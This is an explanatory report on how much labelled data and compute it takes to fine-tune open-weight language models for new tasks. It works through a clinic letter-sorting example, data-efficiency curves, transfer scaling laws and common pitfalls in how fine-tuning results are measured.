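# Data and compute needed to adapt released open-weight models to new tasks

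## What adapting a released model involves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most well-known ones are large language models, which take in text and produce text. People often want to use such a model for a task its developer did not plan for, such as drafting letters in one hospital department's house style. The unmodified model may do this badly or not at all, so they adapt it. The labelled data, compute, memory and skill needed to adapt a model differ by orders of magnitude from one task to the next.

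A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight, or parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model is essentially a file of eight billion weights and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. Training sets the weights by repeating the same steps for each piece of data. The program makes a prediction, then an algorithm measures how far it was from the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

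Pre-training is the first and usually by far the largest round of training. The model learns from general text to predict the next word or word fragment. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model on data for a particular task. Developers do a lot of fine-tuning before release, and anyone who downloads the weights can do more.

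Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training without having to repeat it.

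### What a release contains

A typical release consists of the weights, the code needed to run them and some documentation. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Developers usually keep back the training data and training code, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the description of its data required by the standard open-source definition. Some models, mostly built for research, are published with weights, data and code together. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists OLMo, from the American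 institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia among them.

Some licences permit nearly any use, while others attach conditions, such as a separate agreement for companies above a revenue threshold. For most people adapting a model, the missing pre-training data matter more than the licence. Without the data, people outside the developer can't look up whether pre-training already covered a task, so they can only find out how much the model still lacks by trying it.

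Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online interface without giving them the weights, but the data then go to the provider, which also keeps control of the resulting model. Many hospitals cannot send their data to an outside provider. The University of Minnesota prohibits cloud-based language models, and *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* gives that policy as a reason for fine-tuning Meta's Llama models on local machines to find symptoms in clinical notes.

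Suppose a clinic wants to sort patients' letters into categories such as appointment requests, refills, referrals and questions about test results. It chooses an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model, small enough to adapt on a single graphics card, and keeps everything on site. It has four ways to proceed.

### Four ways to adapt a model

The simplest method is prompting with examples, which leaves the weights unchanged. The clinic writes a prompt that explains the categories, shows some letters already sorted, and ends with the new letter, and the model replies with a category. The model retains nothing afterwards, so the examples have to be included again with every letter. The choice of examples can matter a great deal. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on emergency triage, the sorting of arriving patients into five levels of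 urgency. On one set of hospital records, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the recorded level for 56.8% of patients with no examples and 56.3% with forty. When the forty were the past cases most similar to the patient being assessed, it matched 67.8%. Finding similar cases requires a large stock of labelled ones to search, and the training set here held 10,000 patients.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For the clinic, the input would be an instruction plus a letter, and the output would be the name of the right category. The fine-tuned model no longer needs examples in its prompt. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, which describes a job close to the clinic's, used LoRA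 on one data-centre chip to adapt Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each training example combined a task description, a discharge summary and a clinician's verdict on it. The output can also be much longer than a category. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, a study at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany, used 560 past cases, with each patient's diagnosis and history as the input and the summary letter already on file as the output.

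In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training updates it according to a score for each. This requires a set of inputs and a scoring rule, but no worked answers to imitate. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports using this method in Seoul to adapt Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, on one consumer graphics card. The model generated four answers for each child's triage record. An exact match with the nurse's level earned the highest score, and a program deducted more for rating a case too low than too high. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 58.6%. Giving every child the most common level would have scored 45.0%, and XGBoost, a conventional method that builds decision trees from tables of data, reached 69.4%. The adapted model made fewer gross errors than XGBoost, missing by two levels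 or more in 2.9% of cases against 4.7%. A clinic whose data are already in tables may not need a language model, but one working from letters might.

Continued pre-training repeats the pre-training procedure on text from a single field, which makes the model better at predicting that kind of text. The text needs no labels, because the next word of each document serves as the answer. ClinicalBERT, an older and much smaller language model, was made by training a general model further on hospital notes. The clinic could use years of archived letters in the same way, but this wouldn't teach the model which category each letter belongs in, so supervised fine-tuning normally follows. Lee and colleagues in Pennsylvania call the combination the common recipe for adapting a model to a domain. After both steps, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters matched 63.7% of patients, about four points below the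 67.8% that GPT-4o, a closed commercial model, matched on the same records when given similar cases.

### Labels, and why they run short

A label is the desired output for a given input, such as "refill" for a letter asking for more tablets, or the physician's finished letter for a patient's history. Reinforcement learning often needs labels too. In the Seoul experiment, for example, the program had to compare each answer with the nurse's level to score it.

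The obvious suppliers are people. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, had 280 patient messages from a health system in Illinois labelled by hand with the help of hospital physicians, for a task almost identical to the clinic's. They also needed the physicians and nurses earlier, to settle what the labelling scheme should be. A message such as "Can I schedule soon?" could plausibly count as an appointment request, but the physicians put short, open-ended queries of that kind under "Question". Somebody has to make such decisions before there is a right answer for a model to learn. (The model that did best in their tests was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which is closed, running in the hospital's secure cloud.)

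Existing records can supply labels at almost no cost. Nurses had already assigned a level to each of the Seoul team's 74,170 usable visits as part of their routine work. Similarly, if the clinic's receptionists have filed letters into folders for years, those folders can serve as labels. However, Lee and colleagues warn that the labels in their largest dataset record nurses' first assessments, including mistakes, whereas a smaller Korean dataset has labels that experts later agreed on. A model trained on the nurses' labels learns their mistakes along with their judgement, and testing against such labels counts a correct answer as an error whenever the nurse was wrong.

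A stronger model can also produce the outputs, a practice known as distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated this way. Distillation works less well where the right answer is a local convention. Triage protocols differ between hospitals, and staff mostly learn them on the job, so Lee and colleagues consider it unlikely that a particular hospital's protocol appeared in any general model's pre-training data. A clinic's own sense of what counts as a "referral question" is probably missing too. A larger model could label the easy letters, but staff would have to check the borderline ones.

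For some tasks, a program can check a model's answers automatically. It can run code against tests or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and it can check thousands of attempts using very little compute for each. Other tasks, such as deciding whether a letter is urgent, have no comparable test.

These differences explain why labels are often scarcer than compute. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang examine SkyRL-SQL, a model trained by reinforcement learning to turn questions into database queries. The training run cost $360, and they estimate that its 600 high-quality annotations cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much. This assumes a price of around $100 per annotation, but even at a tenth of that price the labels would have cost about seventeen times as much as the compute. They also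 estimate that leading developers together spent 3.1 times as much on labelling as on training compute in 2024. That estimate is less reliable because it compares labelling companies' revenue with the cost of final training runs alone, leaving out experiments, staff and hardware. The SkyRL-SQL figure is more relevant to somebody adapting a released model, because the model's developer has already paid most of the other costs.

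Pre-training avoids this problem only because its text already exists and developers seldom pay the people who wrote it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, a study of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, estimates that paying people to write the training text from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. The clinic benefits from that labour when it downloads a model, but the model hasn't learned the clinic's filing system, so the clinic must find its own examples to teach it.

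### The models available in late 2026

People adapting a model start from what developers have released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. By this measure, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

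Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026, compared with an average of four months for general capability in the first part of the year. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks made sometime after January 2025, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data, in which case the shorter figures somewhat understate the gap.

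The clinic will not be using Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as the clinic's model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Models that fit on modest hardware are weaker. In September 2026, by Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model on a widely used index. But sorting letters doesn't require a frontier model, and a small one may already have most of the abilities the job requires. How much someone must add to a released model before it can do a new task depends on what the model learned in pre-training, which the download page doesn't show, so the clinic might need thirty labelled letters or thirty thousand.

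## Measuring performance gained per labelled example and per unit of compute

The clinic may need thirty labelled letters or thirty thousand, depending partly on how well it wants them sorted. Any estimate of the data or compute needed for adaptation therefore has to be paired with a level of performance. Researchers can either fix the budget and measure performance, or fix the performance and measure the budget needed to reach it. These two approaches can rank the same methods differently, and small choices about where to start and stop measuring can change the results a lot.

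### The data efficiency curve

A task's data efficiency curve plots the best performance a model reaches against the number of labelled examples used to train it. Researchers can measure the curve by training separate copies of the model on 50, 100, 200 examples and so on, then testing every copy on the same unseen questions. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) reduce this curve to a single number to compare tasks.

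Je and Raffel first rescale accuracy so that 0 is the model's zero-shot accuracy (before fine-tuning and with no examples in the prompt) and 1 is an estimated ceiling, the higher of human accuracy and the best accuracy the fine-tuned model reached. If a clinic's model sorted 60% of letters correctly at the outset and experienced receptionists managed 95%, a fine-tuned model at 81% would score (81 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.6, or 60% of the possible gain. Where extra data made a model worse, they carry the earlier, higher figure forward, since anyone could train on fewer examples.

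Their measure is the area under the rescaled curve (AUC), the curve's average height over budgets up to 5,000 examples. An area near 1 means a few labelled examples give almost the whole gain. The paper formally defines this average on an ordinary scale of the number of examples, but calculates the areas it reports on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the data takes up the same width. Budgets between 2,500 and 5,000, where performance usually changes little, make up half the average on an ordinary scale but about 8% on the logarithmic one.

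### Thirty tasks on one model

Je and Raffel fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, on thirty tasks from fields including medicine, law and finance. Most tasks involved choosing a category or an answer, so a program could mark the responses by exact match. For each task, they ran full fine-tuning on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 randomly chosen examples. The results varied widely between tasks.

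| Task | What the model has to do | Zero-shot accuracy | Best after fine-tuning | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal sequences | Reason about events in order of time | 25% | 100% | 0.770 |
| Circa | Interpret indirect answers to questions | 11% | 91% | 0.671 |
| Banking77 | Sort bank customers' queries into 77 categories | 33% | 93% | 0.434 |
| MNIST in text | Recognise digits drawn with keyboard characters | 9% | 94% | 0.397 |
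| Tracking shuffled objects | Follow who holds what after several swaps | 20% | 95% | 0.256 |
| ANLI | Judge whether one statement follows from another | 39% | 74% | 0.184 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85% | 90% | 0.165 |

Some tasks improved sharply with the first 50 examples, and a few dozen were enough to match human performance. Others barely improved for hundreds of examples and then jumped. Most had levelled off by 5,000 examples, and increasing the number to 10,000 raised average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

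Zero-shot accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of task one has. Temporal sequences and tracking shuffled objects start at 25% and 20% and finish at 100% and 95%, yet their areas are 0.770 and 0.256. Over all thirty tasks, the rank correlation between zero-shot accuracy and area was −0.31. (A rank correlation compares two orderings: it is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.)

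A task can have a low area for reasons other than needing a lot of data. On ANLI, the fine-tuned model stopped at 74% while people reach 92%, so its rescaled curve never rises above about 0.66, however few examples it needs to get there. BoolQ has only five points between start and ceiling. When Je and Raffel repeated their training runs with different random samples, accuracy at the smaller budgets typically shifted by two or three points. That is about half of BoolQ's range, so chance may be a large part of why it ranks last.

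### Predicting the area from 32 labels

Measuring a curve in this way takes the thousands of labels that the clinic hoped to avoid. Je and Raffel therefore looked for something they could compute from a few labels that would predict the area. Their method has these steps:

1. The model answers up to 2,500 unlabelled examples. A program records its confidence in each answer, which is the average probability the model gave to the words or word fragments it produced.
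2. Someone labels 32 examples drawn at random from the least confident tenth.
3. For each of these, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to reduce the error on that example. To save memory, Je and Raffel attach LoRA matrices and compute gradients for those alone.
4. The program compares the gradients in pairs by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The median over all pairs is the task's score, which Je and Raffel call CoS-Low.
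5. A straight line fitted to other tasks converts the score into a predicted area. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the area is 0.545 times the score plus 0.310, so a score of 0.35 gives an area of 0.50.

The idea is that when gradients agree, a change that corrects one difficult letter also helps with the others, so a few labels can improve performance a lot. When gradients disagree, the model has to learn the difficult letters mostly separately. Je and Raffel leave a proper theoretical account to later work.

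They tested the method by predicting each task's area from a line fitted to the other 29. The score had a rank correlation of 0.675 with the measured areas, and the predicted area was off by 0.086 on average, which they report as 8.6% error. Their baseline is easy to beat. It assumes that nothing improves until all 5,000 examples are used, and it was off by 0.391. Going by their published table, guessing the average area of 0.42 for every task would be off by only about 0.12, and the predictor reduces that error by roughly 30%. The alternatives they tried, including gradient size and the model's average confidence, did no better than guessing the average.

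The predictor is also weakest for slow tasks, where mistakes matter most. It predicts an area of 0.31 for a task with unrelated gradients, but seven of the thirty tasks had lower areas than that. The method will overestimate how quickly models learn such tasks unless their gradients actively conflict. Each new model also needs its own fitted line, since the multiplier is 0.797 for Mistral 7B instead of 0.545. Fitting a line on the same thirty tasks takes up to 210 fine-tuning runs, although one group can do this and share the result.

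### From an area to a number of labels

The clinic needs a number of letters, and an area alone doesn't give one. Je and Raffel assume that the rescaled curve has the shape *x^p*, where *x* runs from 0 to 1 along the logarithmic axis and *p* sets how sharply the curve bends. The area under *x^p* between 0 and 1 is 1/(*p* + 1). Setting this equal to the AUC and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (1 − AUC) / AUC

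Reaching a share *y* of the possible gain therefore requires a position of *x* = *y*^(1/*p*) on the axis. The procedure in the paper's appendix converts *x* to a number of examples, *n* = 5,000^*x*, so the axis runs from one example to 5,000.

For a task with an area of 0.8 and a target of 90% of the possible gain, *p* is 0.25, *x* is 0.9⁴ or about 0.656, and *n* is 5,000^0.656, or about 270 examples. With an area of 0.5 and the same target, *p* is 1, *x* is 0.9 and *n* is about 2,100. Treating *x* as a plain fraction of 5,000 would wrongly give 3,300 for the first task. Banking77 is the task most like the clinic's, although it has many more categories. Its area of 0.434 implies about 150 labels for half of the gain and 2,600 for 90% of it.

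These estimates are rough. With an area of 0.8, the estimate is 270, but an error of 0.086 in the area could put it anywhere between about 40 and 700. With an area of 0.5, the same error gives a range of about 1,500 to 2,700. The curve is also unreliable between zero and 50 examples, where Je and Raffel took no measurements. For an area of 0.8, it shows half the gain by the second example.

Je and Raffel compare three ways of deciding how much to label. With a 90% target, labelling all 5,000 examples at once wasted 2,602 labels on average. Labelling the predicted number of examples first, then adding more if necessary, wasted 701 labels and took one extra training run. Labelling in stages and retraining each time wasted none, but took five extra runs. If labels cost far more than small training runs, as Zhu and Kang's figures suggest, the clinic would do better to label in stages. The prediction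 is more useful to someone who must hire annotators for a fixed amount of work, or whose staff spend a lot of time on each extra run.

### Gain over an untrained network

The area compares a model with itself before fine-tuning. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, instead compare it with the same network given random weights, as if pre-training had never happened. They wanted to test a method of making released models costlier to adapt to harmful tasks, so they needed to know how much of the ease of adaptation came from the release. Their first measure fixes the number of examples, *n*:

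Performance gained at *n* = max *M*(*f*(θ, *Dₙ*)) − max *M*(*f*(θʳ, *Dₙ*))

Here θ is the released model's weights, θʳ is a set of random weights and *Dₙ* is a dataset of *n* examples. *M* is the measure of performance, and *f* is one way of adapting the model, with a particular learning rate, number of training steps and so on. Each maximum is the best result among all the ways that someone has the resources to try, and both networks get the same number of attempts, which was 50 in the experiments. Averaging over several values of *n* gives one figure for the task. If that figure is zero or less, pre-training has saved no data.

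The second measure fixes the performance, *p*, which here is a target and not the exponent of the earlier curve:

Compute saved at *p* = *C*(*F*, θʳ, *p*) − *C*(*F*, θ, *p*)

Henderson and colleagues define *C* as the compute spent trying methods from a set *F* until one produces a model that performs at level *p*. Researchers can count this compute in FLOP, training steps, settings tried or hours, but Henderson and colleagues tested only FLOP.

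Both measures show how much pre-training contributes, which is different from how little data or compute a task needs. Henderson and colleagues used a very small language model to identify people's gender from their professional biographies. A network with random weights learned to do this with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pre-training could add almost nothing. The released model showed a clear advantage only after the researchers replaced every pronoun with "they".

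Large models have the opposite problem. An 8-billion-parameter network with random weights would do little better than guess after training on a hundred letters, so the first measure is roughly accuracy above chance. The second has no finite value if the random network never reaches the target. Effective data transferred, a measure used in work on scaling laws, is how much more task data a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained model. Other measures estimate how many bits of information a model learns from its labels.

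### Gain per unit of compute

For reinforcement learning, compute is often the more natural budget, because a model can make many attempts at the same problem. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a project that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, researchers fitted this curve to a model's success rate on unseen mathematics problems:

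Gain at compute *C* = (*A* − *R₀*) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R₀* is the starting success rate and *A* is the ceiling that training approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. Reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times *C*mid if *B* is 1 and three times *C*mid if *B* is 2.

A change to training can raise the ceiling on a model's performance or reduce the compute needed to reach it, and a single figure can confuse the two. When Khatri and colleagues reorganised training so that chips spent less time idle, the model reached a similar ceiling with less compute. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who measured only gain per hour over a short run might choose the wrong change to keep.

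The fits exclude about the first 1,500 processor-hours of training, because including them made the fits less stable. This is a limitation for people with modest budgets. One top-end chip would have to run continuously for two months to get that far, and a clinic would normally stop well before then.

### Where the target goes

Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better on a small budget can fall behind on a large one. When two methods' curves cross, which one appears more efficient depends on the chosen target. The target also changes how many examples a single method needs. On the curve for an area of 0.5, reaching 70% of the gain takes about 390 examples, reaching 90% takes 2,100 and reaching 95% takes 3,300. Reporting only the 70% figure instead of the 90% figure makes the task appear to need less than a fifth as many examples.

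Some targets are out of reach. Je and Raffel note that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the model stayed below about 75% of human level even after 10,000 examples. Treating human accuracy as the ceiling on MMLU gives the fitted curve the wrong shape, which makes the predicted number of labels wrong too.

Researchers often track validation loss, the model's average prediction error on examples held back from training, because it takes little computation. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared it with quality scores on four real business tasks. Lower loss generally went with higher scores when the model, dataset and training method stayed the same, but loss did not reliably rank models from different families. The clinic could therefore use loss to choose among settings for one model, but it should count correctly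 sorted letters when choosing between Llama and Qwen.

### Comparisons without enough tuning

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A method can lose a comparison only because nobody found good settings for it. O'Neill and colleagues ran about a thousand combinations of model, data and settings, and found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so any shared rate would be a bad setting for at least one of them. With each method at its own best rate, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

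The same problem has affected much of the research that claims to improve on LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. Some of these papers reported large gains, including one of 37.2% on a set of common-sense reasoning tests. When the team properly tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, the methods' best results were within one or two percentage points of each other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that many variants beat plain LoRA at low learning rates, where plain LoRA changes the weights too little, but that the advantage often disappeared over a full range of rates.

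This is also a reason for caution about the slowest tasks in Je and Raffel's table. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 throughout, about a third of the best rate for full fine-tuning in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. The datasets differ, so the higher rate might not carry over, but some tasks might have needed fewer examples with other settings.

### Weak starting points and familiar tests

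Gain is measured from a model's accuracy before training, so understating that accuracy inflates the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including some that reported large improvements from a single example or from random rewards. In most of them, the reported accuracy before training was well below what standard evaluations found for the same model. One paper reported a starting accuracy of 49% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while a standardised evaluation found 64.3%. It reported a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards, but about 15 of those points could be due to the lower starting figure.

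The forum post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* questions gains reported in other papers. Those gains could still be real, because nobody had tested the trained models in the same corrected way as the baselines. A reader made this objection under the post. Better testing might also have raised the accuracy after training by fifteen points. The authors replied that they would have liked to re-test the trained models, but that to their knowledge the papers had not released them. The gains therefore remain unproven, but they have not been shown to be false.

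A fair test of fine-tuning on a few labelled examples compares it with putting the same examples in the unmodified model's prompt. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) made this comparison with ten examples. Every fine-tuning method except the paper's own overfit the ten examples and did worse than the unmodified model with the examples in its prompt. With thirty examples, most methods improved on the task but lost some accuracy on other tasks. A clinic with ten labelled letters would probably do better to put them in the prompt than to fine-tune on them.

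A base model may also score low before adaptation because it doesn't know what form the answer should take. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every model, including the original, a short round of reinforcement learning on one labelled problem, followed by training on the test questions with the model's own most common answer as the target. The gap almost vanished. Models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a stronger system kept an advantage, so in at least some cases fine-tuning had improved more than familiarity with the task.

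They also showed that the gain per example depends on what the examples contain. When they fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points.

Sometimes a model has already seen the test problems in its training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Training with correct rewards still improved the model on these problems, but random rewards did not reliably improve it. When a model appears to learn from almost no information on MATH-500, it may therefore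 be recalling memorized answers.

Training data that contains examples of a task can have a similar effect even if the test questions never leaked. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data of two early fine-tuned versions of Llama for RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. One version's data held 33 examples of the task, and its accuracy rose by 10.6% over the original model. The other's held none, and its accuracy rose by 3.1%. The two versions differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. But RTE is one of Je and Raffel's thirty tasks, and most of the others are public too, whereas the clinic's filing system is not, so its curve could well rise more slowly than those of similar-looking public tasks.

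### Costs left off the bill

A measure based on 100 training examples can leave out many other labelled examples that were used along the way. Je and Raffel, for instance, decided when to stop training using a validation set of up to 20% of the training set's size. Henderson and colleagues chose settings using their whole evaluation set, even when the network could train on only a handful of examples. This suited their purpose, which was to give an attacker every advantage, but a clinic that copied the method would need many more labels than the *n* training examples in the formula.

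Choosing which examples to train on also takes compute. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) therefore counts selection and training against a single compute budget. The least demanding selection method it studies compares words and needs almost no compute. A more elaborate one calculates each example's gradient, which takes about as much compute as training on that example once. Scoring an entire collection this way therefore uses about as much compute as a full pass of training, before training begins.

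Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and found that elaborate data-selection methods often picked better data but were almost never the best use of a fixed amount of compute. They estimate that gradient-based selection is worthwhile only if the model being trained is about ten times the size of the one doing the selecting. For selection based on how well a model predicts each example, the ratio is about five. Both methods become more worthwhile when the scores can be reused for several training runs. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) draws the same rule from this work, that compute-heavy selection needs enough later training to justify the compute it uses. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) also lets the compute budget determine how many examples to use, as well as which ones.

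Searching for good hyperparameters can cost more than either. Fifty attempts at each of Je and Raffel's seven dataset sizes would take 350 training runs for one task. Much of that search may be unnecessary for LoRA, because O'Neill and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.001 came close to the best result for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on all four of their tasks. The clinic could start from that learning rate and spend most of its effort on labelling letters.

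## Scaling laws that predict fine-tuning results

A data efficiency curve describes one model on one task, and drawing it takes many training runs. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to runs of different sizes and then use to predict the results of runs they haven't done. For fine-tuning, it usually predicts loss on unseen examples from the number of parameters, the amount of pre-training data and the amount of fine-tuning data. Nearly all such laws are power laws, in which multiplying an input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same corresponding factor. If error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.15, each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.15, or about 0.9.

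### Effective data transferred

The first law of this kind for language models came from OpenAI. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of widely differing sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, while others had first trained on ordinary text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pre-trained model, the team worked out the effective data transferred, *D_T*, which here is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed, starting from random weights, to reach the same loss. They fitted it with:

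*D_T* = *k* · *D_F*^α · *N*^β

*D_F* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word positions. For models pretrained on text, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

The exponent β sets how quickly the benefit of pre-training grows with model size. It was 0.38 for both kinds of pre-training, so Hernandez and colleagues suspect it depends on the network's design and the target task. The exponent α sets how quickly the benefit grows with fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues treat α as a measure of distance, where a smaller α means the pre-training data were closer to the task. Adding other programming languages to the text lowered α to 0.096 and raised *k* to 210,000.

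Dividing *D_T* by *D_F* shows how many times over pre-training multiplies the fine-tuning data:

Multiplier ≈ *k* · *N*^β / *D_F*^(1 − α)

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, *N*^β is about 774 and *D_F*^α is about 9.7, so *D_T* is 19,000 × 774 × 9.7, or roughly 142 million characters. That is about 470 times the fine-tuning data, whereas Hernandez and colleagues plot the same case with a multiplier of about 1,000. A twofold error is small on a chart that covers several orders of magnitude, but it would matter to a clinic that had paid for 300 labels and needed 600.

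The formula also shows how much more fine-tuning data would have the same effect as a larger model. Ten times the parameters multiplies *D_T* by 10^0.38, or 2.4. Getting the same increase from fine-tuning data alone takes 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 130, times as much data. Equal amounts of effective data mean roughly equal loss here because a model that starts from random weights with little data gains almost nothing from being larger. With the constants for models pre-trained on mixed text and code, matching ten times the parameters takes about 9,000 times the data. The figure is higher because extra Python adds little to what those models have already learned from other code.

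The benefit of pre-training on ordinary text might have come from Python already in that text. Before fine-tuning, the larger models performed about as well as would be expected if Python made up 0.3% of it. To test this explanation, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the pre-training data. If the Python already there had explained the benefit, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times, so most of the benefit came from other text.

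The law holds only while fine-tuning data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as less than a tenth of the amount a model needs to come within 1% of its best possible performance. They tested only one target, Python, which the models learned by predicting unlabeled code. The experiment doesn't show that the exponents 0.18 and 0.38 would apply to sorting letters.

### Model size, pre-training data and tuning method

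Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, predicted the loss directly, without comparing each model to one trained from scratch. They pre-trained their own models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, one set on English and German and another on English and Chinese. They then fine-tuned these to translate between each pair of languages and to summarise articles in four languages. Their law, with the exponents renamed *a* and *b*, is:

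Loss = *A* / (*X*^*a* · *D_F*^*b*) + *E*

*X* can be the number of model parameters, the amount of pre-training data or the number of parameters that a method such as LoRA adds. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *X* and *D_F* became, and the rest of the loss is reducible. Because the terms in *X* and *D_F* multiply, doubling the model's size removes the same share of the reducible loss whether there are ten thousand fine-tuning examples or a million.

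They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a short series of numbers placed before each input. The fitted exponents were:

| Task | Method | Model size | Pre-training data | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Full | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| English to German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.081 |
| English to German | Prompt tuning | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.051 |
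| English to Chinese | Full | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| English to Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.025 |
| English to Chinese | Prompt tuning | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| Summarising | Full | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 |
| Summarising | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.073 | 0.030 |
| Summarising | Prompt tuning | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.025 |

For German with full fine-tuning, doubling the model size removes 30% of the reducible loss, doubling the pre-training data removes 14% and doubling the fine-tuning data removes 10%. With LoRA, the figures are 22%, 12% and 5% respectively. Model size has a larger exponent than pre-training data in every row of the results table, which suggests that a larger released model is usually a better choice than one trained for longer. Adding trainable parameters to LoRA or prompt tuning made almost no difference.

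Zhang and colleagues recommend LoRA or prompt tuning for a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning for millions. They give no general figure for the point at which one method overtakes another because it varied too much between tasks. They fitted the LoRA and prompt-tuning curves on 8,000 to 90,000 examples and the full fine-tuning curves on 100,000 or more, so some of the difference in the last column could come from the range of data rather than the method.

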